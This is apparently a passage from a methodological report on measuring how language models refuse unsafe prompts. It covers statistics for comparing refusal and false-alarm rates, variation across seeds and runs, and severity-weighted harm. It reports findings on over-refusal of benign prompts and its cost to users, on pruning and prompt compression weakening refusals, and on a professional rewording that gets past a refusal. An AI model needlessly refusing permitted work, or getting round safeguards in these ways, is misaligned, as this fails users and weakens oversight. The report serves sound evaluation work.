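Pruning often lowers H considerably. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* (2026) deleted layers from small models in several families. Before pruning, the models refused 66% to 97% of unsafe prompts, and afterwards 29% to 51%. The researchers then retrained the pruned models to repair the damage, and the result depended on the training data:

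| Version of a Qwen model | H | FA | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 97% | 51% | 1.9 | −1.0 |
| Pruned, then retrained without safety examples | 50% | 6% | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Most of the change is in the criterion. Although H nearly halved, d', calculated here from the two rates, fell only a little, so the model lost less judgement than the drop in H suggests. The original model refused half of all benign prompts, so it had a lot of room to become less cautious. When the retraining data did include safety examples, the pruned model went back to refusing about as often as the original, including on benign prompts.

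Results for quantization are more reassuring. *SafeStart* (2026), summarising earlier work, describes it as close to neutral for most models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) notes that quantization can weaken or strengthen refusals, and that moderate compression to 4 bits per weight sometimes preserves or improves a model's trustworthiness. Developers can't predict the effect from the amount of compression alone, so they need to measure both rates again on the compressed model.

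Heavy compression can also produce nonsense. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) sorted outputs into genuine refusals, coherent harmful answers and incoherent text. After quantization, 33.9% were genuine refusals and only 1.9% were incoherent. Pruning did more damage, with a sharp change once it had removed between 30% and 50% of the weights. A badly broken model could therefore appear to have a high H if the judge only checks for harm.

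Compressing the prompt can change the refusal rate more than compressing the model does. Some systems turn a long prompt into a short series of internal vectors to save computation. In *Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (2026), this cut one Mistral model's refusal rate on harmful prompts from 62.82% to 10.9%. Its refusal rate on safe prompts stayed near zero, but it had started there and could not have fallen much.

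After compression, the model could still reconstruct the prompts accurately. According to the published abstract, compression weakened the internal signal that normally leads to a refusal, and strengthening that signal brought refusal rates almost back to normal without retraining. This is fairly good evidence that the prompts' meaning was still present but the model wasn't acting on it.

Shire and Kim cite an anonymous paper that found a similar result for compressed models. After compression, a probe could still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones, even though the model no longer refused as it used to. A good AUROC therefore shows that a guard could still use the information, but H is needed to check whether the pipeline does.

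### A sequence of checks

A tester who finds a low H can run four checks, starting with the one that takes the least work. All four should use the same prompts and preferably compare the model with an earlier version.

One way to test whether a model can identify prompts that break the policy is to ask it directly about each one. If it labels them well, it can identify them, even if it answers them anyway. The tester should present the options in both orders, because the order can decide the answer. In Laubrock's study, one base model labelled 89% of the chat messages AI-written with one order and none with the other. Recording the probability of each label is also better than recording only the label, since the probabilities may rank the prompts correctly even if the model always gives the same answer.

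If the labels are poor, the tester next trains a probe on some of the prompts and tests it on others from different sources. A classifier based on word frequencies provides a useful comparison. If neither the labels nor the probe can separate the two sets of prompts, but an earlier version of the model could, the model has probably lost the information, although it could still be there in a form that a simple probe can't read.

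A knowledge test then shows whether the answers to the missed prompts could have helped anyone, but it does not measure safety. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two models questions about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking, both as multiple choice and with the options removed. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even for questions that they usually refused in open form. They answered those questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused. Multiple choice therefore measures a model's knowledge well but gives almost no information about H.

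The last check is a threshold sweep. The tester varies the threshold, or the system prompt if the model itself does the refusing, until FA is close to its earlier value, and then measures H again.

| Cause of the low H | Direct labels | Probe | H at the earlier FA |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't recognise target prompts | Poor | Poor | Still low |
| It recognises them but doesn't act on that | Good or poor | Good | Still low |
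| Its threshold is higher | Usually good | Good | Back to about its earlier value |

The table omits the knowledge test because its result can be consistent with any of the three causes. The causes can also occur together, as in the pruned Qwen model, which had a much higher threshold and a slightly lower d'. Moving that model's threshold back would recover most, but not all, of the lost H.

A customer who uses a model through its developer's servers usually can't run all four checks, because training a probe requires access to the model's activations. The missing probe hardly matters if the model labels the prompts well. If it labels them poorly, the customer can put about 16 labelled examples in the prompt and ask again. A clear improvement would suggest that the model can still tell the prompts apart, but no improvement would leave the question open.

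## When is a small difference between two refusal rates real?

Suppose one guard refuses 20 of 250 harmless prompts and another refuses 15 of the same 250. Their false-alarm rates are 8% and 6%, a difference small enough that a different set of 250 prompts could easily have reversed the order.

The test prompts are a sample of everything users might send, so a measured rate will differ somewhat from the true one. For a rate p measured on n prompts, the typical size of this error (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n). This gives 1.7 percentage points for the first guard and 1.5 for the second. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors, or 2.3 points.

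A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the estimate, and intervals built this way contain the true value in about 95% of tests. Here the difference is 2 ± 4.5 points, so the first guard's true refusal rate might be anywhere from 2.5 points lower than the second's to 6.5 points higher.

### Comparing the guards prompt by prompt

That calculation treats the two guards as if they had received different prompts. Since they received the same ones, a tester can look at each prompt separately:

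| | Second guard refuses | Second guard answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guard refuses | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| First guard answers | 7 | 223 | 230 |
| Total | 15 | 235 | 250 |

McNemar's test uses only the 19 prompts on which the guards disagree. If the guards were equally strict, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. Nineteen tosses split 12 to 7, or more unevenly, about 36% of the time (p = 0.36), so this result is weak evidence of a difference. Pairing narrows the interval from ±4.5 points to ±3.4.

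Under the exact version of the test, a five-prompt difference can't be significant at the usual 5% level, whatever the individual answers were. In the most favourable case, the first guard refuses everything the second does plus five more prompts, and p is 2 × (½)⁵, or 0.0625. Significance requires a difference of at least six prompts, which is 2.4 percentage points on a set of 250.

A high p-value doesn't show that the guards are equal, because the test may simply be too small. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of prompts a paired comparison needs. For a 5% significance level and 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists), it works out as:

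Prompts needed = 7.85 × (share of prompts with disagreement − difference²) ÷ difference²

The guards above disagree on 7.6% of prompts and differ by 2 points, so the tester would need about 1,480 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the guards were tested on separate sets of prompts, each would need about 2,550. With only 250 shared prompts and the same amount of disagreement, the true difference would have to be nearly 5 points for the tester to have the same chance of detecting it.

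Kotawala checked 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard of general ability and found that 11 of the gaps were too small to detect reliably with the number of questions used. In one pair, a lead of 0.46 points on 10,042 questions had a p-value of 0.049 by one version of McNemar's test and 0.054 by another. Detecting a gap that small reliably would take about twice as many questions. Kotawala also tried five standard formulas and tools for planning such tests. With three of them, correcting the output for pairing by hand gives half the right number of questions.

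### Rates near zero

The usual confidence interval fails for very low rates. If a guard refuses none of 250 harmless prompts, the formula gives 0% ± 0, even though the guard might still refuse other harmless prompts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that such intervals are usually far too narrow on small, specialised test sets, and recommend other methods for sets with fewer than a few hundred items.

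One common alternative is the Wilson interval. It includes every possible true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the possible rate and not from the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

| Refusals in 250 prompts | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (0%) | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.5% |
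| 3 (1.2%) | −0.1% to 2.5% | 0.4% to 3.5% |
| 20 (8%) | 4.6% to 11.4% | 5.2% to 12.0% |

A guard with no refusals in 250 prompts could therefore still have an FA of 1.5%, or 15,000 needless refusals per million harmless requests.

Comparing two low rates takes a lot of prompts. The table gives the number each guard needs for 80% power if the tester treats the samples as independent:

| True FA of the two guards | Prompts per guard | Expected refusals |
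|---|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | 2,300 | 46 and 23 |
| 0.5% and 0.25% | 9,400 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.10% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

In every row, a tester needs to observe about 70 refusals in total to tell a rate from one half its size, which takes many prompts when refusals are rare. A developer can collect 47,000 prompts from live traffic, but writing that many by hand is impractical. A sample of 5,000 conversations, the size Anthropic used for its January 2025 figure, would contain about five refusals at an FA of 0.10% and two or three at 0.05%.

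### Prompts that come in families

All these formulas assume that each prompt provides separate information. But many test sets contain variants of the same request. If a guard refuses one question about killing a computer process, it will probably refuse a paraphrase too, so the second prompt adds little information.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect with maths problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of a small model's score across draws of 100 problems was 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only ten templates.

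Survey statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per family. The correlation ρ is 0 if results within a family are no more alike than any others, and 1 if they are always the same. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of unrelated prompts that would be equally informative. In the maths test, ρ was about 0.74, so 100 problems from ten templates gave about as much information as 13 unrelated ones. For tasks grouped by the software project they came from, ρ was only about 0.04.

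Qiu didn't study refusals, so ρ for a refusal test could be anywhere in between. OR-Bench rewrote each harmful request into five harmless prompts. If ρ were 0.5 within each group of five, the design effect would be 3, and 1,200 prompts would give the same precision as 400 independent ones.

The standard remedy is to calculate the error from whole families. Miller (2024) found in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Another way is to draw families at random, with replacement, thousands of times and measure how much the rate varies. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a safety benchmark for AI agents, does this because its 1,249 test cases come from only 152 original ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) likewise resamples whole questions instead of individual paraphrases.

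Resampling works badly with very few families. With ten templates, Qiu found that ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling the templates raised this to 85%, which is still too low. Using an estimate of ρ from earlier tests brought it close to 95%.

Grouping is not always a problem. XSTest has 25 safe prompts of each of ten types, and a new version of the test would have the same mix. Differences between types therefore add no sampling error if a tester only wants to know how a guard handles those ten types. They do matter if the tester wants to generalise to other types of safe prompt that look unsafe.

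### Repeating the same test

A model can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next. Developers control much of this randomness with the temperature, a setting that determines how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds (the numbers that start a random number generator). A judge labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. At a temperature of 1.0, the label changed between seeds on 13% to 24% of prompts, depending on the model. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks the most likely word, it still changed on 5% to 12%.

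A model can answer the same prompt differently at temperature 0 because computers process requests in batches, and the makeup of a batch slightly changes the rounding. This can change one word, which can then change the rest of the answer. The judge also sometimes labels identical answers differently. For one model, at least 9 of the 81 prompts whose labels changed at temperature 0 had five identical answers, so only the judge could have caused the change.

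The overall refusal rate changes much less between runs than the share of prompts with changed verdicts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose two runs of the same guard disagree on 10 of 250 prompts, or 4%. Their refusal totals will typically differ by about three prompts, which is a little over one percentage point. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) reports verdict changes on 1.0% to 4.3% of its test cases between runs at temperature 0, nearly all of which cancelled out. Testers can measure this noise by running one guard twice and comparing the runs as if they came from two different guards. If the gap between two versions is no larger than the gap between two runs of one version, it is weak evidence that the versions differ.

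Miller splits the variance of a score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the answers. Repeating each prompt shrinks only the second part. If the chance of a refusal is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the prompts, asking each one twice cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. Most refusal tests would gain less, because models consistently refuse or consistently answer most prompts.

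Lowering the temperature is not a good way to get a more precise result. In the same example, a temperature of 0 turns a 60% chance of refusal into a certain refusal and a 40% chance into a certain answer. That removes the randomness within each prompt but makes the prompts differ more from one another, and the total variance stays the same. It also means testing a setting the product may not use.

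### Training the same guard again

McNemar's test can show that two trained models differ in refusal rate, but not that the difference comes from their training methods, because a second training run with the same method might give a different result.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, studied this with two base models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. They trained them further on two general instruction datasets, with any questions about safety removed. They repeated each run with five seeds and saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data. This gave 150 checkpoints, including those from an extra experiment in which the Llama model learned from its own answers. They then measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each checkpoint fulfilled, which is roughly 1 − H.

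In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another, after the same training on the same data. The sampling error for such a difference is about ±5.5 points, so the difference would be statistically significant in a test of those two checkpoints alone. The checkpoints probably do differ, but someone who had used a different training method for each would have wrongly attributed the seed's nine-point effect to the method.

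A spread of nine points over five runs suggests a standard deviation of about 4 points between seeds. With one training run per method, the interval for the difference between two methods would be at least ±11 points, however many prompts the tester used. Five runs per method would narrow it to about ±5 points.

Variation between seeds also made the effect of temperature harder to detect. The Llama models fulfilled more unsafe requests on average at a temperature of 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges for the five seeds overlapped a lot, so a study with one seed could have found the opposite. Temperature made no clear difference to the Mistral models. When Fraser and colleagues tested the same checkpoint five times, the results varied more after the further training than before. The main finding, that further training made the models fulfil more unsafe requests, held for every combination of model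 and dataset because the effect was large.

Larsen later also found that refusals vary between runs. Unlike in the earlier work, however, the models complied least often at the highest temperature, possibly because their answers became less coherent. The direction of the temperature effect is therefore unreliable.

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) provide much more evidence on seeds in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They pretrained three 1-billion-parameter models on each of 25 data recipes, then gave each model the same safety training with two seeds, producing 150 models. On a large set of disguised harmful requests, the data recipe accounted for 49% of the variation in how often models failed to refuse, the pretraining run for 32%, and the safety training seed for 19%. These estimates have wide uncertainty ranges (12% to 70% for the recipe), but chance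 in training seems to matter about as much as the choice of data.

In the same study, two models that shared a base model and differed only in the safety-training seed failed on almost exactly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. For models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation was 0.811. A paired test should therefore help most when a developer compares two versions built from the same base model, which is also the most common case.

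These were all small models, and larger ones may be more consistent. But in the experiments with political requests, FA on XSTest still varied by up to 8 points between seeds on Qwen3-8B, which isn't one of the smallest.

### Testing on another day

Results can also change between test dates, for instance because a company updates a hosted model without changing its name. Zhang and colleagues, who separated a guard's refusals from those of the model behind it, tested 18 combinations of model, guard and prompts on more than one day with the same settings. The share of harmful answers differed between days by 0 to 10 percentage points, with a median of 2, and nine in ten differences were no larger than 6. These figures are for harmful answers rather than refusals, and each test had only 100 prompts, but a two-point change between dates is unremarkable.

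Careless record-keeping can produce differences that look like drift. Zhang and colleagues at first seemed to have found changes of 43, 44 and 51 points, but these came from comparing different experiments whose recorded guard settings or folder names happened to match.

Differences between refusal rates measured on the same day are more reliable than comparisons of raw rates from different days. When the team repeated its main experiment in full, the gaps between pairs of test conditions within a round changed by a median of 3 points from one round to the other, although one fell from 23 points to 10. Gaps of only a few points could change sign. Anyone comparing two guards should test both at the same time, and repeat the comparison on another day if the difference is small.

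### Choosing the winner on the test set

Developers often train many checkpoints and report the best one. If they choose it on the same prompts they use to measure the reported rate, that rate will make the checkpoint look better than it is.

If 20 checkpoints all have a true FA of 8%, some will refuse fewer than 20 of 250 prompts by luck. The best of them will score about 5% on average if their errors are independent, and a developer could announce a three-point improvement that doesn't exist. Checkpoints tested on the same prompts have correlated errors, which makes the apparent improvement smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the best would score nearer 6%.

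Thresholds have the same problem. Say a developer sorts the scores of 250 harmless prompts and sets the threshold at the third-highest, so that the guard refuses only the two prompts above it and the measured FA is 0.8%. On new prompts of the same kind, thresholds set this way will give an average FA of 1.2%, and the FA for any one of them could easily be anywhere from 0.3% to 2.5%, because the threshold depends on just three prompts.

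The solution is to make the choice using one set of prompts and report results on another. Chang and colleagues apply the same principle to repeated answers. They used half of a model's answers to find the prompts it failed on most often, then used the other half to measure its failure rate on those prompts. Chance failures that led to a prompt being selected therefore did not count towards the measured failure rate.

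Testing many differences and reporting the significant ones is another form of selection. With 20 independent comparisons and no real differences, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a p-value below 0.05. The Holm correction limits this risk by requiring the smallest of 20 p-values to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. Zhang and colleagues applied it within four groups of related tests, and 24 of their 54 comparisons remained significant.

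### Reading a difference of one to three points

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShallowDefend*, compare ways of training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests that a user spreads over a long conversation. To measure over-refusal, they used the 250 safe XSTest prompts. These are some of their results, with 95% Wilson intervals and with the percentages converted back into prompts:

| Version | Safe prompts refused | FA |
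|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25 | 10.0% ± 3.7 |
| DPO | 26 | 10.4% ± 3.8 |
| SDGO | 29 | 11.6% ± 4.0 |
| MUSE-D | 21 | 8.4% ± 3.5 |
| New method, rule-based reward | 51 | 20.4% ± 5.0 |

DPO, SDGO and MUSE-D are earlier training methods. Someone skimming the table might conclude that MUSE-D reduces over-refusal by 1.6 points. A reader can check that claim in five steps, without the raw data:

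1. Convert the difference into prompts. MUSE-D refused four fewer than the untrained model. Even if those four were the only disagreements, the exact McNemar test would give a p-value of 0.125.
2. Compare the difference with the intervals. When two intervals are about equally wide, the interval for the difference is about 1.4 times as wide as either, or about ±5 points here. This is a better check than whether the two intervals overlap, since they can overlap slightly even when the difference is significant.
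3. Count the comparisons. The full table has ten other versions to compare with the untrained model, so a few small improvements would be likely by chance.
4. Look for a second training run or a second model. Ma and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, and there MUSE-D raised FA from 7.2% to 20.4%. They had to use training data with many more refusals for that model, so this isn't an exact repeat, but it hardly suggests that MUSE-D reduces over-refusal in general.
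5. Check that the prompts, judge, threshold and test date were the same for both versions, then look at the other rate. On five sets of harmful conversations, MUSE-D raised the average share of safe replies from 59.9% to 67.2%, with intervals of less than ±2 points.

The claim fails at the first step, and Ma and colleagues warn against reading much into the small XSTest differences. With their own method, however, the model refused 26 more safe prompts than the untrained model did. That is a rise of 10.4 points, with an interval of about ±6, so it is very unlikely to be sampling error. For MUSE-D, the table supports the more modest conclusion that this version of the model became safer in long conversations, while its over-refusal may have fallen by almost 7 points, risen by 3 or 4, or not changed.

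## What does a well-measured refusal rate still miss?

An accurate refusal rate still gives every missed prompt the same weight and leaves out what the user received instead of a refusal. This is true even when a tester has dealt with all the problems described so far, and the labels are right, the refusal judge makes few mistakes, the sets are large, and the two guards have the same FA.

### Severe and mild misses

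A guard that lets through a request for an insulting poem has missed one target prompt, and so has a guard that lets through a request for help with a nerve agent. In this invented example, two guards have the same FA and the same H on a target set of 900 mild prompts and 100 severe ones:

| | Guard A | Guard B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild prompts missed | 98 of 900 | 60 of 900 |
| Severe prompts missed | 2 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
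| H | 90% | 90% |
| Harm, if a severe miss counts as 10 mild ones | 118 | 460 |
| Harm, if a severe miss counts as 100 mild ones | 298 | 4,060 |

The unit of harm is one mild miss. The general formula adds up the severity levels:

Expected harm = sum of (requests × miss rate × harm per miss)

With the heavier weight, guard B lets through almost 14 times as much harm as guard A. The result also depends on how common severe requests are. If only 1 in 1,000 target requests were severe, B would let through slightly less harm than A at the same weight, because it stops more mild requests. At that frequency, B would again be much worse if a severe miss counted as much as 1,000 mild ones.

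The weights are hard to choose because harms differ so much in size. Anthropic has drafted a five-band scale, from none to critical, for grading ways around its cybersecurity safeguards. Each band is several times more serious than the one below. If each were five times more serious, one critical weakness would count as much as 125 low ones.

A tester can avoid choosing weights by reporting H separately for each severity level. The essay *Measuring Refusal Quality Without Rewarding Blanket Refusals* recommends a hard limit on severe failures and a separate tolerance for needless refusals, so that good results on mild prompts can't make up for bad ones on severe prompts. This requires more severe prompts than most test sets contain. Guard A's 2 misses in 100 give a 95% confidence interval of 0.6% to 7.0%, which is too wide to check a strict limit.

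### What the answers contain

H also counts every answer that isn't a refusal as a miss, even if the answer is useless to a wrongdoer. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that was asked to write fake news. The model wrote an obviously joking headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and pointed out that the headline was false. A phrase list counts this answer as a miss.

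Wan and colleagues collected 1,040 answers that two Llama models gave to harmful requests under attack. One of the researchers labelled 48 harmful. A phrase list classed 68 answers as non-refusals, but the researcher labelled 27 of those (40%) not harmful. The list also classed 7 harmful answers as refusals. These are one person's labels, and the standard varied with severity. For weapons and hacking, an answer with steps counted as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, while fake news counted only if it was plausible enough to do damage.

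A model may decline most of a request but still reveal the one dangerous detail, and an accurate judge might reasonably count that response as a refusal. A refusal may also depend more on how a question is worded than on what the answer would contain. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) shows OpenAI's o3 refusing a blunt question about igniting a material used in fireworks, but fully answering a professional-sounding version that asked for the same information.

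Rubric scoring fills this gap by grading the content of the answer. StrongREJECT, a 2024 method by Alexandra Souly and colleagues, has a judge decide whether the model refused and, if it didn't, how specific and convincing the harmful information is. A simple score of this kind, with both grades on a scale from 0 to 1, would be:

Harm score = 0 for a refusal, otherwise (specificity + convincingness) ÷ 2

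If a response's score is the average of its grades for detail and believability, a vague answer with grades of 0.2 and 0.4 scores 0.3, while a detailed, believable one might score 0.9. But an apology followed by harmful content scores 0 if the judge labels it a refusal, so it is better to grade the content whether or not the model apologised.

Yuan and colleagues grade safety and helpfulness separately. A reasoning model rates the harm in unsafe answers as negligible, low, moderate or high, taking into account how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. Safe answers get a helpfulness grade from 1 to 4. Suppose a user asks for a false news report that a bank has collapsed. The grades below are illustrative:

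| Response | Refusal? | Harm | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with that" | Yes | None | 1 |
| An absurd story about a whale swallowing the bank | No | None | 1 |
| An apology, then a believable report | Depends on the judge | Moderate | Not graded |
| An explanation of how false rumours cause bank runs | Depends on the judge | None | 2 |

On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. If both models had given unsafe answers to 10% of the prompts, about 1.5% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers would have been moderately or highly harmful, compared with 4.3% of o3's. OpenAI graded its own models, but the outside reviewers it hired, who didn't have OpenAI's policy, also rated fewer of GPT-5 Thinking's answers clearly unsafe than o3's.

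Scoring answers with a rubric again requires choosing a threshold. Wan and colleagues classed 4.6% of answers as harmful when they counted scores of 3 or more out of 5, but only 1.3% when they counted just scores of 5. Reporting how many answers got each score avoids the choice. Some papers report both kinds of measure. *The Safety-Aware Denoiser for Text Diffusion Models* (2026), for example, gives the refusal rate beside two harm scores so that readers can distinguish refusals from harmless answers.

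### Clarification and safe help

A model might respond to a question about shoplifting methods by asking whether the user runs a shop. The model has neither refused nor complied, so a yes-or-no score can't classify the reply well.

Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses into six categories. Besides testing how system prompts affect d' and c, they measured whether a prompt that asks for one kind of response makes it more common:

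| Category | What the model does | Share under other prompts | Share under prompts that ask for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Answers the request | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Refusal | Declines without a concrete alternative | 15.5% | 20.8% |
| Clarification | Asks for information before acting | 32.3% | 47.4% |
| Safe help | Holds back the unsafe part and offers a safe alternative | 2.77% | 6.75% |
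| Hierarchy preservation | Follows a higher-priority instruction over a conflicting one | 1.32% | 9.12% |
| Source isolation | Treats quoted or retrieved text as material, not as instructions | 0.23% | 0.96% |

The largest shift in percentage points was towards clarification, which a refusal rate leaves out. More detailed system prompts reduced compliance from 46.0% to 41.0%, but refusals rose only from 14.5% to 17.4%. Other responses together made up the remaining two points. About three quarters of the requests came from a test of conflicting instructions, so a test with only harmful and harmless prompts would probably give quite different shares of each response.

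Some developers now train models to give safe help. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. The first learned to refuse or comply, and the second learned to help as far as the policy allowed. On malicious prompts, the two were about equally safe, but the second version's safe answers scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on the four-point scale. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of the second version's answers safe, against 87% of the first's. They found the second version's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the first's 30%. A tester who counted only flat refusals would probably give the second version a lower H, although it was no less safe overall.

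### Rerouting to a weaker model

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a rival model on another model's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered it and the user got a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure is neither H nor FA, because it mixes harmful and harmless requests, a session can contain many requests, and the user may still have received a useful answer.

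The refusal rate can also depend on what happens after the classifier flags a request. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!*, Fable 5 has a setting that determines whether it refuses flagged requests or hands them to Opus 4.8. Anthropic used a blocking mode for the cybersecurity tests it published at launch. With identical classifier verdicts, a tester could measure an H near 100% when flagged requests are blocked and a much lower H when they go to Opus 4.8, if that model answers most of them. It is clearer to report separately how often the classifier fires and what the user then receives.

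A false alarm does less harm when a better model handles the rerouted request, even if the false-alarm rate stays the same. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the launch settings could reroute some legitimate scientific and security work. By August, flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

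Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that weakened some answers without telling the user. The blog post *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, citing Anthropic's system card, says the safeguard applied to requests about developing frontier language models. WinBuzzer (2026) says it targeted distillation, and reports that Anthropic apologised and replaced it with a visible fallback. Researchers had objected that hidden weakening could distort evaluations. A refusal judge would have counted the weakened answers as ordinary ones, so harmless requests that triggered the safeguard wouldn't have raised FA.

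### What a refusal costs the user

FA counts needless refusals but doesn't measure how much they bother people. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, had 480 people in the US rate eight chatbot responses each, or 3,840 in total. Before each response, participants read a neutral question and a benign or malicious motive for asking it. They then rated a full answer, a partial answer, or one of three kinds of refusal on seven-point scales. The table shows the average difference from a full answer:

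| Response | Satisfaction | Willingness to use the chatbot again | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct refusal | −3.45 | −2.98 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −2.19 | +2.31 |
| Refusal that suggests something else | −2.74 | −2.25 | +2.27 |
| Partial answer, without actionable details | −1.41 | −1.21 | +1.11 |

These effects are large, given that full answers averaged about 5.5 for satisfaction. A partial answer lowered ratings less than half as much as a direct refusal did. Two guardrails with the same FA could therefore annoy users to very different degrees.

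The motives participants acted out made almost no difference to their satisfaction. They preferred full answers even when playing someone with bad intentions, so user satisfaction is a poor measure of safety. However, Zheng and colleagues couldn't check how well participants kept to their roles, and the study used mild questions, such as a request for classic jokes.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied what real users do after a refusal, using two public collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. A model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer a nearly identical one in another, and Kireyev treated such cases as a natural experiment. He measured whether the user sent another message after the model's first reply, adjusting statistically for the prompt's content and riskiness.

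The study covers 15 models, some in more than one set of conversations, for a total of 19 combinations. Thirteen combinations had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by about 3 to 17 percentage points, and the other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The drop for GPT-4o was 7.6 points in general traffic but 2.9 in a sample with more risky prompts, so the effect of a refusal seems to depend partly on who the users are.

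For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer, but adjustment reduced the difference to about 3 points, which could have been due to chance. People who send risky prompts tend to leave sooner whatever the model replies. The method still assumes that no hidden difference between the prompts affects both whether the model refuses and whether the user continues.

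When a user sends another message after a refusal, it isn't always a good sign. Kireyev estimated that a refusal from GPT-3.5 Turbo raised the chance of another message by 8.2 points, though the interval ran from −5.9 to 22.2. Of the non-empty messages that followed that model's refusals, 78% repeated or escalated the refused request. The study covered only prompts that a moderation tool had scored as at least slightly risky, so the refusals include justified ones. The results don't show how much harm a needless refusal does, or whether the user came back the next day.

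Kireyev cites an earlier analysis by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes in Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers. Refusing on ethical grounds reduced a model's win rate from 36% to 8%. The analysis didn't adjust for differences between the prompts, and a vote against a refusal may come from someone whose request should have been refused.

### Fixed tests and determined misuse

H is an average over a fixed target set that the tester chooses before the test begins. Someone determined to misuse a model can learn from each refusal where the guardrail is weakest, and may need to succeed only once.

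Suppose two guards each refuse 99% of a target set, so H is the same for both. If the first guard's misses are isolated accidents that are hard to repeat, while the second's all come from one weakness that anyone who finds it can exploit every time, the second guard is much easier to defeat.

A perfect refusal score on a fixed set of requests is good evidence of how a model responds to similar requests, but much weaker evidence of how it responds to a skilled person with time to spare. In Anthropic's launch tests of Fable 5, the model complied with none of an outside partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner used publicly known ways around refusals. Anthropic's bug bounty found no general way around the safeguards in over 1,000 hours, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test.

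Anthropic says that completely preventing such weaknesses is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly to find and use. The time, money or number of queries that skilled testers need to find a serious weakness measures this more directly than H does. Cunningham and colleagues, for example, count weaknesses per thousand queries. However, measures of effort depend on the testers' skill as well as on the guardrail.

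A model can also refuse in one run while still having a substantial probability of producing harmful text, as Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) point out in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*. They estimate that probability by examining many possible continuations of an answer, up to a limited length. Two models with the same measured refusal rate can differ in this probability.

### The case for the refusal rate

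Defenders of the refusal rate can accept all of this and still prefer it for routine work. Kireyev's refusal labels cost about 30 cents per 1,000 conversations, while a serious attempt to defeat a guardrail can take skilled people hundreds of hours. A tester can run the same prompts after every update, and an auditor can reread the outputs and recount the refusals without having to decide how much worse helping with a weapon is than writing an insult.

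The more detailed measures can also be less reliable. In a check on 105 answers, the automated judge used by Gupta and Tanwisuth agreed with a human rater on 18 of 21 refusals but only 5 of 27 cases of safe help, and it labelled most of the rest compliance. The rater was sometimes inconsistent too, so some of the disagreement reflects how hard safe help is to define. A simple count of refusals may be more useful than a detailed breakdown if testers can't apply the categories consistently.

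Crude measures are good enough to detect large differences. Wan and colleagues compared two attacks on two models using eight ways of judging the answers, from a phrase list to detailed rubrics. With all eight, the same attack succeeded more often, by at least 58 percentage points. Their results differed on which model was safer against the weaker attack, where the human labels showed little difference between the models.

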